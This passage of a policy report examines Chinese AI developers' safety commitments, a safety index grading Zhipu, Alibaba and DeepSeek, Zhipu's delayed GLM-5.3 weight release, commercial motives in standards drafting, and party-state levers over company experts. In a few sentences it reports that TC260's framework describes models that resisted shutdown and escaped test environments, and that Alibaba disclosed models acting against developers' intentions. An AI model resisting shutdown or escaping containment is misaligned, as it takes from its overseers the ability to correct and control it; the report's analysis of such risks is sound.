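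The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents, test results and answers to its own survey up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. One of the experts was Zeng Yi, a Chinese researcher who is also one of CnAISDA's leaders.

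The grades by area show where the Chinese companies did badly:

| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |

Zhipu and Alibaba did best on current harms, where they scored above Meta (D-) and xAI (F). This area includes tests of how models respond to harmful requests, as well as privacy, watermarking and military use. China's filing process requires developers to test their models' answers, which may have helped. However, the index uses different tests, and Meta and xAI may have lost marks on other indicators.

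The companies may have kept their promise to red-team models despite the F for risk assessment. The grade depends on tests of dangerous abilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and checks by outsiders. A Chinese company that red-teamed a medical chatbot thoroughly and kept the results private would fulfill the promise as written but earn little credit in the index.

Clearer evidence is the institute's finding that none of the three companies had published a safety framework by June 2026. This does not breach the AI Safety Commitments, which do not include publishing one. But Zhipu had also signed the Seoul Commitments, under which its framework was due before the Paris summit, almost 16 months earlier. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

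In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Chinese framework with explicit danger thresholds. They tested 18 models for dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with cyberattacks. Chinese developers could therefore follow a local example instead of copying an American one.

The index has several limits as a measure of Chinese companies. Its indicators for voluntary commitments include the Seoul Commitments, a European Union code of practice and reporting to the G7, but not the AIIA pledge. Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer it. The safety reports that companies give the CAC during filing also do not count as public documents, so a company could do more than its grade suggests.

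The reviewers took Chinese regulation into account. They concluded that the three companies' ratings largely reflected rules imposed on them rather than their own safety leadership, and described relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of extreme risks. Chinese rules include no test for several of the dangers the reviewers had in mind, although the companies might answer that obeying a regulator is more dependable than making voluntary promises.

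The reviewers' recommendations to Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek also match word for word. This may mean that the companies share the same weaknesses, or that the reviewers lacked the information to tell them apart. The reviewers did find some differences in the companies' practices. Alibaba had safety staff in both its Qwen model team and the group's security team, and disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. Zhipu had measures for handling incidents and for risks from using its models internally.

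The summer edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so a small change in grade between editions, such as Zhipu's fall from D to D-, need not reflect a change in the company's practices. DeepSeek's fall to an F is larger, but the added indicators affect it too.

### Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu took a more concrete step after the index closed. It launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August. According to ITHome's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the company said it had used the two weeks for extra safety assessment because of the model's skill in cybersecurity.

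There was good reason for caution, because a model that can find flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a criminal break in. Lü (2026) reports in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to show that a vulnerability can be exploited, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, more than twice the previous version's result.

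Zhipu also worked with more than ten security teams, including groups from Tsinghua, Qi An-Xin and Tencent. They found 2,436 vulnerabilities, 1,097 of medium or high severity, in 269 software projects, and began submitting them to China's national vulnerability databases. This work helps defenders by finding flaws in other people's software. Lü calls it red-teaming, but it is not the testing the AI Safety Commitments require, which is attacking GLM-5.3 to find out whether it can be misused.

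Zhipu added systems that screen risky requests to the model and monitor its work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. These protections are strongest on Zhipu's own servers, because someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring. The licence also allows users to modify the model, which could make it less likely to refuse malicious tasks.

The licence does require a security review for some users. According to Li Zixuan, the head of Z.ai, this applies to organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. The condition covers large cloud companies, which could spread the model widely, but not small criminal groups. It could also serve Zhipu's commercial interests, because those companies could compete with Zhipu in selling access to the model.

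A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. The researcher saw the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated in managing the risks of open models.

The delay fits Zhipu's promise of appropriate safety measures for open-source projects, and the extra assessment fits its promise to test models before release. The Seoul Commitments could also explain both steps, since they require signatories to assess severe risks before deploying a model. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and other developers of open models had made the same AIIA promise in December 2024. If the Concordia AI researcher is right, neither they nor Zhipu publicly delayed releasing model weights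 for safety reasons in the following 19 months.

The model's new abilities explain the timing better. Zhipu may also have wanted to avoid new restrictions. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that Chinese models were rapidly catching up with the world's best, and that policy analysts thought China might soon change how it regulates open models. A careful release would help Zhipu argue that companies could manage the risk themselves. It also suited the company's marketing, which presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for cyber defence.

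The case that the pledge influenced companies is stronger for the July 2025 disclosures, because CAICT requested them to show how signatories were carrying out the pledge. Comparable evidence for GLM-5.3 would be an internal Zhipu document that cites the pledge as a reason for the delay, or testimony from the staff who decided to wait.

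## Commercial interests in committee work and standards

Companies that lend staff to standards work can have mixed motives, just as Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 served both safety and marketing. The work takes time that employees could spend on products. In return, a company can hope for early knowledge of new requirements, tests that suit its products, higher costs for rivals, credibility with buyers and regulators, patent royalties and prestige. There is good evidence for only some of these gains.

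### Early knowledge and higher costs for rivals

Early knowledge is the easiest gain to demonstrate, because a company gets it just by taking part. The rules for models on phones, for example, appeared only in the final version of GB/T 45654-2025, which outsiders could read on TC260's website from 30 June 2025, four months before it took effect. Members of the drafting group could have seen the rules while revising the text, some time between July 2024 and April 2025. A phone maker in the group, such as Oppo, could therefore have started work on the required safety module months before a competitor outside it.

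A few months matter because a company needs a filing number before it can lawfully launch a public chatbot. In June 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange published listing guidance for large-model developers that do not yet have much revenue. They must have completed any legally required filing, so a failed safety test could delay a company's listing as well as its product.

Companies can also learn of official plans without joining a committee. Zhipu's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) lists "routine regulatory communications" and "government symposiums" among its channels to officials. By 2025, Zhipu was no longer among the drafters of the generative AI standard, but its staff may have heard about changes to it in such meetings.

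Standards can put small rivals at a disadvantage because much of the cost of compliance is the same for companies of any size. A chatbot with ten thousand users needs the same bank of 2,000 test questions as one with ten million, and people must judge at least 1,000 of its answers. Zhipu says it has a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, 50 times the minimum in the standard's appendix. It spent about 3.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, so the cost of a few thousand test questions would be negligible.

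A small company can avoid most of this work by building its app on a model that has already passed, because the app then needs only registration. But this makes the company a customer of Alibaba, Baidu or another developer with a filed model, so large developers benefit from the filing procedure, though it also burdens them. There is no evidence that they asked for this arrangement, and small companies would be worse off if every app needed a full assessment.

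### Credit with buyers and investors

The most explicit promise of a commercial reward is in a call for drafters of a guide to safety and compliance for generative AI products. The call offers contributors official certification and "policy incentives in bidding and qualification applications", according to AI Engineering's summary in *China Launches First Generative AI Product Compliance Standard*. If buyers gave contributors an advantage in bidding, a company could recover the cost of its experts' time by winning a single large contract.

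The promise is weak evidence that drafting standards helps companies win government contracts. AI Engineering is a technology blog repeating someone else's notice. The guide's organisers, a chamber of commerce and the Zhihe Standard Center, do not award government contracts, and they had an incentive to make the work sound rewarding. The blog also calls the guide a national standard, which a chamber of commerce cannot issue. A procurement rule that gave bidders points for drafting standards would be much stronger evidence.

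Under the Shanghai listing guidance, by contrast, developers should demonstrate their technical lead with evidence such as research breakthroughs and recent rankings in model evaluations, and should report downloads and user numbers. The guidance does not mention writing standards, but a company could still cite its standards work to meet a separate requirement that it set an example for the industry.

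When Zhipu prepared to list in Hong Kong, the six main strengths it advertised to investors included its models, academic roots and management team, but not its work on standards. The filing steps in Guangzhou's guide include no credit for drafting standards, so drafters' advantage in filing probably comes from knowing the tests well.

### Patents and prestige

A company can profit directly from a standard by owning patents that the standard relies on. A patent is "standard-essential" if nobody can comply with the standard without using the invention. Its owner can seek royalties from every company that complies, although standards bodies usually ask owners to license such patents on fair and reasonable terms. Huawei earns royalties from patents essential to mobile phone standards.

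GB/T 45654-2025 leaves little room for such patents, because it mostly sets results, such as a 90 percent pass rate, and lets developers choose how to reach them. The recent national standards on how AI agents connect are more likely to involve them, since two agents can communicate only if they use compatible methods.

The government is preparing for more standard-essential patents across the economy. Its intellectual property plan, *2026 年知识产权强国建设推进计划* (2026), calls for official guides on how to apply for and license them. In its 2025 group standard on AI services for minors, the Cyber Security Association of China warns that the text may involve patents and takes no responsibility for identifying them. Such warnings are routine and do not show that anyone holds a relevant patent. Zhipu reports 86 invention patents but does not link any to a standard. Royalties remain a plausible motive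 for working on standards, but there is no documented case in AI safety.

Prestige is better documented. Zhipu's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* says that in 2025 the company "organized or participated in" writing or revising four standards: one national, two industry and one group standard. That wording could mean anything from leading a project to attending a few meetings, and the report does not name the standards. It also says that Zhipu plays a "key role" in building China's system of AI standards.

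Ant Group also calls itself one of the "primary contributing units" to national standards on generative AI, including GB/T 45654-2025, in an article from its technology account that BestHub reposted as *China Issues First National Standard on Generative AI Service Security*. That standard's preface lists Ant 13th of 41 drafting organisations. Ant may have done more than its position suggests, but customers who read only the company's article would probably overestimate its role.

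### Group standards as a business

Companies have more control over group standards, which associations can publish without a ministry's approval. The video platform Kuaishou leads the drafting of a guide to intellectual property in generative AI (*生成式人工智能知识产权指南*), which was open for comment in 2025. The Zhihe Standard Center, run by a private company, organises the work. The China Electronics Chamber of Commerce approved the project through its standards committee and administers the standard.

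All 39 drafting organisations are companies or law firms, including Alibaba, the AI developer Baichuan and the phone maker Xiaomi, with no university or state institute among them. Ten sell legal or intellectual property services. A law firm that helps write the guide can present itself to clients as an authority on it. Kuaishou helps shape advice on a legal question that affects its own AI products. Zhihe appears to run such projects regularly as a business, since it is also an organiser of the compliance guide whose drafters were promised credit in bidding.

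No organisation on the list represents writers or artists, whose work developers may use as training data. Some of the companies own copyrights, including the video site Bilibili and the games company 37 Interactive, so the drafters do not all have the same interests. But individual illustrators, unlike games companies, usually cannot afford to negotiate with an AI developer.

A group standard can also gain authority by becoming a national or industry standard. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association encourages its members to help write group standards, and encourages applications to convert mature ones. Companies could therefore write a standard among themselves and submit a finished draft to the state. The authorities would still have to accept it, and state institutes could rewrite it at that stage.

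State bodies have a larger part in some group standards from the start. A police research institute, the Beijing Internet Court and the China Youth and Children Research Center helped draft the guidelines on minors, alongside Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. MiniMax had an obvious interest in the subject because it runs the companion app Xingye. It may have hoped that the voluntary guidelines would make binding rules unnecessary, but the ban on virtual partners for minors followed six months later.

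### Ant and the World Digital Technology Academy

Companies' commercial interest is clearest in international standards, because a certificate can help them sell products where a Chinese regulatory filing means little to customers. Ant has written an international test and benefited from it.

In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a non-profit organisation, released two documents at a side event of a United Nations conference in Geneva. Feng reports in *China's Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia* that Ant employees wrote one, *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024), and that researchers from Nvidia, Meta and other organisations wrote the other, on testing generative AI applications. Feng also reports that companies including Google, Microsoft, Ant, Baidu and Tencent reviewed the document on generative AI applications.

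Eleven months later Ant International, the group's overseas business, announced that the payment app AlipayHK had received a security certificate under the testing method that Ant's staff had written. The company said AlipayHK was one of the first technology operators in the world to receive one, and presented the certificate as proof that its risk technology was strong.

Ant's engineers may have included the attacks they knew best in the test, which would give Ant's products an advantage even if nobody intended it. The test could also be demanding and AlipayHK well protected, so the certificate does not prove that Ant rigged the test. Results for competing products would help distinguish these explanations, especially if a rival with good security failed on points where Ant's usual methods did well.

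WDTA owns the copyright to the test document, forbids any use of it without written permission and issues the certificates. Ant's experts were therefore writing for an organisation that could turn their text directly into a commercial credential. A chatbot that meets TC260's standard gets no comparable credential, only the same filing number as every other approved service.

The connection with the United Nations makes the certificate more impressive. Ant International describes WDTA as operating "under the UN framework", and WDTA's honorary chairman, Peter Major, also chaired the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in 2024. TechNode wrongly reported that the United Nations had published the two documents, so its readers could easily have taken a non-profit's voluntary documents for official UN standards. It also got the title of one wrong, calling it a framework for developing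 talent.

WDTA introduced a third document, on supply chain security for large language models, in Shanghai that September. Chen and Feng, in *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu and Microsoft*, report that Google and Meta also took part. American companies have their own commercial reasons to join, and their presence makes it harder for Ant to slant a text unnoticed. It also makes the documents more useful to Ant, since a customer outside China may trust a standard more if Google and Microsoft helped produce it.

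### What it means that China "led" 78 standards

The official figures for international standards are much larger but give less detail about companies. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports a November announcement by the State Administration for Market Regulation. Of the 78, the regulator worked with companies and research institutes on 29 basic standards and coordinated 15 technical bodies in developing the other 49, which cover uses such as smart cities and manufacturing.

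The announcement does not define "led". At ISO and IEC, the main general-purpose international standards bodies, a standard normally goes through these steps:

1. A national member or another authorised body proposes the project and suggests someone to lead it.
2. The countries taking part in the relevant committee vote on whether to start.
3. The project leader coordinates experts from several countries, who write the text.
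4. National members vote on the draft. It needs two-thirds of the votes of the countries taking part, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it.

"Led" therefore probably means that China proposed a standard or supplied its project leader. Either role lets a country set the initial scope and write the first draft, which others then have to argue against. But China cannot adopt the text alone, and a company that supplies the project leader has to persuade foreign experts who may work for its competitors.

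Some of the 78 may also be unfinished, because the regulator spoke of leading their development. For standards in all fields, by contrast, *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (Cheng, 2026) reports that China led the "formulation and release" of 285 international standards in 2025. SESEC's *Major Outcomes of China’s International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan* puts the total for the five-year plan that ended that year at 1,079. AI is thus a small part of a wider effort to get Chinese technical work adopted abroad.

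The regulator also announced a guideline that China and several other countries had developed on risks such as deepfakes and model poisoning. It called this the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. WDTA had published its documents on generative AI two and a half years earlier, so the claim holds only if organisations like WDTA don't count or security testing is a separate subject.

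Xinhua does not name any of the companies behind the 78 standards. The speakers at a symposium on international AI standards in Beijing in May 2026 give some idea of which companies are interested, though this does not show that they wrote any of the 78. The World Internet Conference, which Alibaba and Tencent helped to found, lists experts from Baidu, iFlytek, SenseTime, Lenovo, Honor and Sangfor, among others. They discussed "market opportunities" and practical difficulties in standards for responsible AI. Wei Kai of CAICT, the secretary-general of MIIT's AI committee, chaired the meeting, so the companies were discussing their commercial prospects with someone who also coordinates domestic standards.

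### Testing the capture argument

Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the regulated industry and not the public. Critics make this charge against Western AI companies too. Applied to Chinese standards, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies supply expertise that the state needs.
2. Their interests differ from the public's.
3. The state cannot check what they tell it.
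4. Standards therefore come to favour the companies.

The state needs company experts, but it can also ask the state institutes and academics listed first among the drafters of GB/T 45654-2025. The institutes and academics know less than companies about what a test costs to run on a service with millions of users, or how an unreleased model behaves, so companies have most influence on these subjects.

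The second premise is true of some questions. Companies save money if they can train on users' conversations without asking first, and users lose some control over their data. On other questions, company and public interests overlap, since a cloud provider that leaks its customers' secrets will lose business.

Companies also have conflicting interests, for example over chip supply and pass rates, so rivals in the same drafting group can expose each other's exaggerations. This protection fails when all of them would benefit from the same omission. No developer has a commercial reason to demand an expensive test for deception or resistance to shutdown, and the standard does not include such a test.

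The filing procedure gives officials access to a model, so they can check many claims about it, but claims about cost are harder to verify. If every company says a human reviewer costs a certain amount, officials have few independent figures to compare that with. They may also have little time to investigate when hundreds of services apply each year.

Revisions to the generative AI standard do not clearly show that companies controlled the process. The standard lost several duties, but it also gained costly ones, such as regular inspections for backdoors, which companies would probably not have added if they had been in control.

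CSET's editors suspected that regulators cannot enforce the stricter clauses. If they are right, the costly clauses are weaker evidence against capture, because a company might accept a demanding rule if it expected lenient inspections. Records of how many services fail the safety test, and why, would show whether these clauses have any effect.

Official policy also makes capture hard to distinguish from the deliberate support for industry that Angela Huyue Zhang describes. The goal of the government's 2024 guide to AI industry standards, in CSET's translation, is "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry". If officials choose rules that cost companies little in order to meet that goal, the public could be as poorly protected as under capture, but removing company experts from the drafting group would not solve the problem.

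Gaps in the membership of the drafting groups further support the capture argument. The listed drafters of GB/T 45654-2025 are all companies, universities and state bodies, with no consumer associations or independent civil society groups. Those groups could comment on the public draft but could not take part in the later revisions. Participation is also difficult for small companies, because TC260 expects participants to finish assigned tasks and attend meetings on time. This would take up a large part of the engineering time at a start-up with ten employees.

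State institutes can speak for the public to some extent, as with the youth research centre that helped write the guidelines on minors. No such body helped write the intellectual property guide. The risk of capture is therefore greater in group standards like the guide, which companies and their lawyers draft alone, than in TC260's standards, where state institutes lead the work and regulators use the result.

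## Party-state control over company experts

A company can capture its regulator only if it has some freedom to push back. Chinese AI developers cannot launch a chatbot without permission from the officials they advise, and some now also depend on the state for funding and for permission for their staff to travel. The party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs) therefore has several ways to influence what company experts say and how far officials listen to them.

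### Appointments and filing

Ministries choose the members of their expert committees, as MIIT did for its AI committee, so an official can leave out a difficult expert without giving a reason. ByteDance has no seat on TC28 or the humanoid robot committee, but it may never have asked for one. A member losing a seat after criticising a policy would be stronger evidence that ministries use appointments to control opinion.

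Filing gives the CAC more direct power over companies. Baidu presented its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after receiving approval. If Singer and Sheehan are right that Baidu lobbied for softer rules that year, it was lobbying the agency whose approval it was awaiting. A company in that position has good reason to keep its objections private and technical. The wait doesn't appear to have been a punishment, because competitors such as Zhipu and SenseTime opened their chatbots at about the same time.

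### Party organisations and special shares

The party's constitution requires a party organisation in any company with at least three full party members, and the Company Law obliges companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a private company, the organisation's formal task is to promote party policy and see that the company obeys the law, and it does not run the business.

In April 2018, regulators ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, its app for sharing jokes. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised for content that conflicted with core socialist values. He promised to strengthen party-building in the company and to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The apology is good evidence that party work helps a developer repair relations with regulators, but weak evidence about technical advice, because it concerned the content ByteDance published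 rather than what its engineers told a ministry.

The state can also buy a small stake that carries special rights, known as a special management share or "golden share". According to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares*, the CAC ordered internet news services to adopt the golden share system in 2017. A year earlier, the media regulator had advised state investors to ask for a stake of at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report in the NZ Herald.

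Two AI developers have such shareholders:

- **ByteDance.** A fund connected to the CAC took 1 percent of a main Chinese subsidiary and the right to nominate one of its three directors. The fund's choice, Wu Shugang, has a say in strategy, acquisitions and the division of profits, as well as some control over content, according to AsiaFundManagers.
- **Alibaba.** In January 2023 an entity under the CAC's investment fund took 1 percent of a subsidiary, and the unit appointed a director named Zhou Mo. The CAC has a mid-level official of the same name, but the NZ Herald does not confirm that they are the same person.

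Business records show that the state holds shares in Alibaba, but the rights attached to such stakes are often unclear. Law professor Angela Huyue Zhang told Global Finance (*Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*) that the state's stakes in ByteDance and the social media company Sina let the government appoint a director and veto important decisions.

The stakes seem intended to control media. The Alibaba stake was meant to tighten control over content on its video site and web browser, and Oster and Osawa link the ByteDance stake to oversight of social media and news. A director who helps set ByteDance's strategy could conceivably also influence its position on a chatbot rule. The state's stake has not brought ByteDance a seat on either of the two committees with full rosters.

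### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek relied for years on its founder's hedge fund and refused outside capital, then raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. The only exception was the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly, kept its votes and can sell earlier, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. The account comes from the technology news site The Information, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

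The state fund paid 1 billion yuan for its stake in DeepSeek, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026). A luggage maker with an indirect holding disclosed figures that value the company at about 351 billion yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). At that valuation, the fund would own about 0.3 percent. It cannot outvote Liang, but it has a formal vote, which Tencent lacks despite investing ten times as much.

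Lazarus (2026) reported in May, in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, that DeepSeek's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government. Later accounts give the state a much smaller role. According to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, Liang himself supplied 20 billion yuan, although earlier speculation was that a different state fund would lead the round.

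State investors took a larger part in the next round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined it. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the round's registration records include the state carriers China Mobile and China Telecom.

Graylin, Triolo and colleagues write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite its success. That gives its staff a reason not to embarrass officials. But Liang met Li Qiang some 17 months before the state fund invested, so that expectation doesn't explain why officials first wanted to hear from him.

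Graylin and colleagues found that central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, but that firms planning to expand abroad often resist state investment because state ownership can hurt them there. Chinese AI companies can therefore refuse the state something it wants, at least in private.

### Travel limits

Leading AI staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026). The report's anonymous sources said the limits applied to people whom agencies considered strategically important. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk, citing a later Bloomberg story, reported that by late September the authorities had extended the limits to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. The measures are not a total ban, and it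 is unclear whether they cover the families of everyone affected.

Li Qiang signed a related regulation, which took effect on 15 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4, in Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows the commerce ministry and other departments to bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits other exit bans to between six months and three years but sets no limit for this one. Under Article 6, officials need not tell the person about a ban if doing so could affect national security.

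This regulation does not explain the approvals that Bloomberg describes. Article 4 applies to people who have broken a rule, whereas the staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek reportedly need permission because of the work they do. *841 号令深度解读*, a law firm's commentary (Song and Guan, 2026), concludes that the regulation adds no general requirement to get approval to leave. The approvals must have some other basis, possibly an unpublished one.

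The clearest case of an exit ban on an AI executive predates the regulation. In March 2026 the authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving China while they dealt with Meta's acquisition of the company. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that studies export controls, writes that Article 4 now gives such bans a clear legal basis. The case concerned a foreign takeover, so it is not evidence that officials use exit bans to punish critics.

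Travel limits could still affect expert advice, because someone who needs approval for each trip will find it harder to attend standards meetings abroad or compare results with foreign safety researchers. Separate rules on outbound investment, in force since July 2026, restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad in some cases, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

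Experts might also be more careful about what they say if they fear losing permission to travel. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned that the new regulation gives China a "wide remit" and that outsiders will learn how it is applied only from actual cases.

### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai on 24 October 2020. Ten days later regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which now helps write AI standards. The market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021, and that summer the CAC stopped the ride-hailing company DiDi from taking new customers.

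These events are well documented, but Ma's speech may have affected only the timing of the halt, because regulators were already worried about Ant's lending. Executives could still see that a famous founder had publicly attacked regulators and lost the listing within days.

It is harder to know how much the memory of the crackdown affects company experts today. It did not stop companies from seeking changes to the generative AI measures in 2023, if accounts of their lobbying are correct, but it may have led them to do so quietly. A company with no fear of punishment might also sensibly choose private talks to seek a technical change, so a preference for such talks is weak evidence of the crackdown's effect.

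### Political content comes first

The state's priorities also limit which advice is useful to it. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to uphold core socialist values and prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang 2026) describes information control as a core design requirement.

The same priority affects how developers test their models. GB/T 45654-2025 prescribes the subjects of 1,130 test questions, at least 400 of which must concern violations of socialist core values. Company experts can advise on how to find and block such content, but not on whether to block it.

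In a November 2025 report, CAICT found that Chinese and foreign safety tests use similar methods but cover different subjects. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT wrote that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks (dangers from the most advanced models) and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

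CAICT also proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority, because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control over a very advanced AI is a medium-to-low priority, because CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term, though extremely severe. This second ranking depends heavily on the judgement of likelihood. By September 2026, TC260's third framework already described models that had resisted shutdown and broken out of test environments.

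CAICT's own safety benchmark narrowed over the same period. Its first version, in April 2024, covered subjects such as a model's "appeal for power" and hostility to humanity. Jeffrey Ding notes in ChinAI that the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact.

Cybersecurity gets more attention. The November report includes tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. CAICT rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. The published results show that CAICT, a state think tank, does not depend on these leading companies to learn about the risks of their models.

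Official interest in other risks has also grown. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the second version of TC260's framework combined the party's "unwavering focus" on information content with growing concern about the misuse of open models and loss of control. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on AI agents. The report mostly covers practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but Concordia AI sees some concern about human control in the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI's biological risks.

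These topics are not forbidden. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued in an academic journal that the State Council should have the power to suspend AI development that threatens human survival.

Company experts may have their own reasons to say little about such risks. At Shanghai's main AI conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues found that loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI laboratories, though it was gaining attention in some safety institutions. The laboratories treated safety as a compliance matter and already considered the rules burdensome. Developers would have reason to stay quiet even without political pressure, because loud warnings about loss of control would invite another expensive test.

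### Warnings from company staff

Some company researchers have nevertheless warned about dangers largely unrelated to political content. In November 2025 Reuters reported a rare public appearance by a senior DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Chen was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to threaten jobs within five to ten years and to take over much of the remaining work in the following decade. He said technology companies should warn the public.

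DeepSeek's researchers described more technical dangers that September in their *Nature* paper on the R1 model. Attackers could trick the model into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and better reasoning could make the plans more practical. Anyone could also weaken the published model's protections by training it further, which matters because DeepSeek's strategy depends on publishing its models.

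Zhipu's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 reflected a similar concern. Concordia AI's autumn briefs also report that ByteDance has a new safety department and that Moonshot AI's Kimi has limits on its use for cyberattacks. These steps suggest that more than a few researchers are now concerned about misuse, though the new department may have little power over releases.

None of these warnings criticises a government decision. Chen's forecast is about the responsibility of technology companies, and the other examples concern the companies' own models. Some company researchers have publicly supported official policy. Researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba endorsed China's "misunderstood" system of AI regulation, according to the headline of a November 2025 article by Vincent Chow in AI Safety in China's reading list.

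Ma's speech, which was about finance, remains the best-known case of an executive at a company now active in AI openly opposing Chinese regulators. Graylin and colleagues heard complaints in Shanghai about burdensome AI rules but did not name the people who made them.

It is unclear whether a researcher at a Chinese AI company has ever resigned over a government decision. Some staff at Western laboratories have publicly explained why they resigned, but a Chinese researcher who did so might risk future jobs or permission to travel. A researcher who leaves without explanation could therefore be doing so in protest, for a better job or because of a dispute with a manager.

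### Legitimation or bargaining?

One of the two main interpretations of this mixture of consultation and control is that the state uses company experts to legitimise what it has already decided. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a study of European immigration policy, Christina Boswell argued that governments often value experts for the authority they lend as well as for what they know. If this interpretation is right, officials will consult companies late, publicise the meetings, change little afterwards and prefer experts who agree with them.

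The other reading is that the state needs companies' knowledge and has to bargain for it. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988) showed how Chinese agencies with overlapping powers negotiate because none can easily impose its will on the others. Andrew Mertha's "Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0" (2009) added that outsiders can influence policy by finding allies inside rival agencies. If this reading is right, company experts should have the most success when they are consulted early, when a question is technical, and when a body such as MIIT or the NDRC has its own reasons to support them.

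Baogang He and Mark Warren argued in *Authoritarian Deliberation* (2011) that Chinese leaders can let discussion influence decisions while keeping the power to decide. Consultation gives leaders information and cooperation, and makes their rule look more legitimate. Rory Truex's *Making Autocracy Work* (2016) found that deputies in China's legislature pass on citizens' views about many everyday problems but avoid sensitive political reform, a pattern he called "representation within bounds."

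| Case | What happened | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| AIIA work on deepfakes, 2019–2020 | The CAC sought companies' help two years before it published draft rules | Bargaining |
| Accuracy of generated content, 2023 | Officials relaxed a duty that developers could not meet | Bargaining |
| Socialist values in the same measures | Officials kept the duty | Legitimation |
| Liang's meeting with Li Qiang, 2025 | State media publicised a discussion of a text that officials had already drafted | Legitimation |
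| Export controls on AI, 2026 | Officials met large technology companies, and the later proposal did not end open weights | Bargaining, but only weakly |
| Travel approvals, 2026 | Agencies restricted company staff | Neither |

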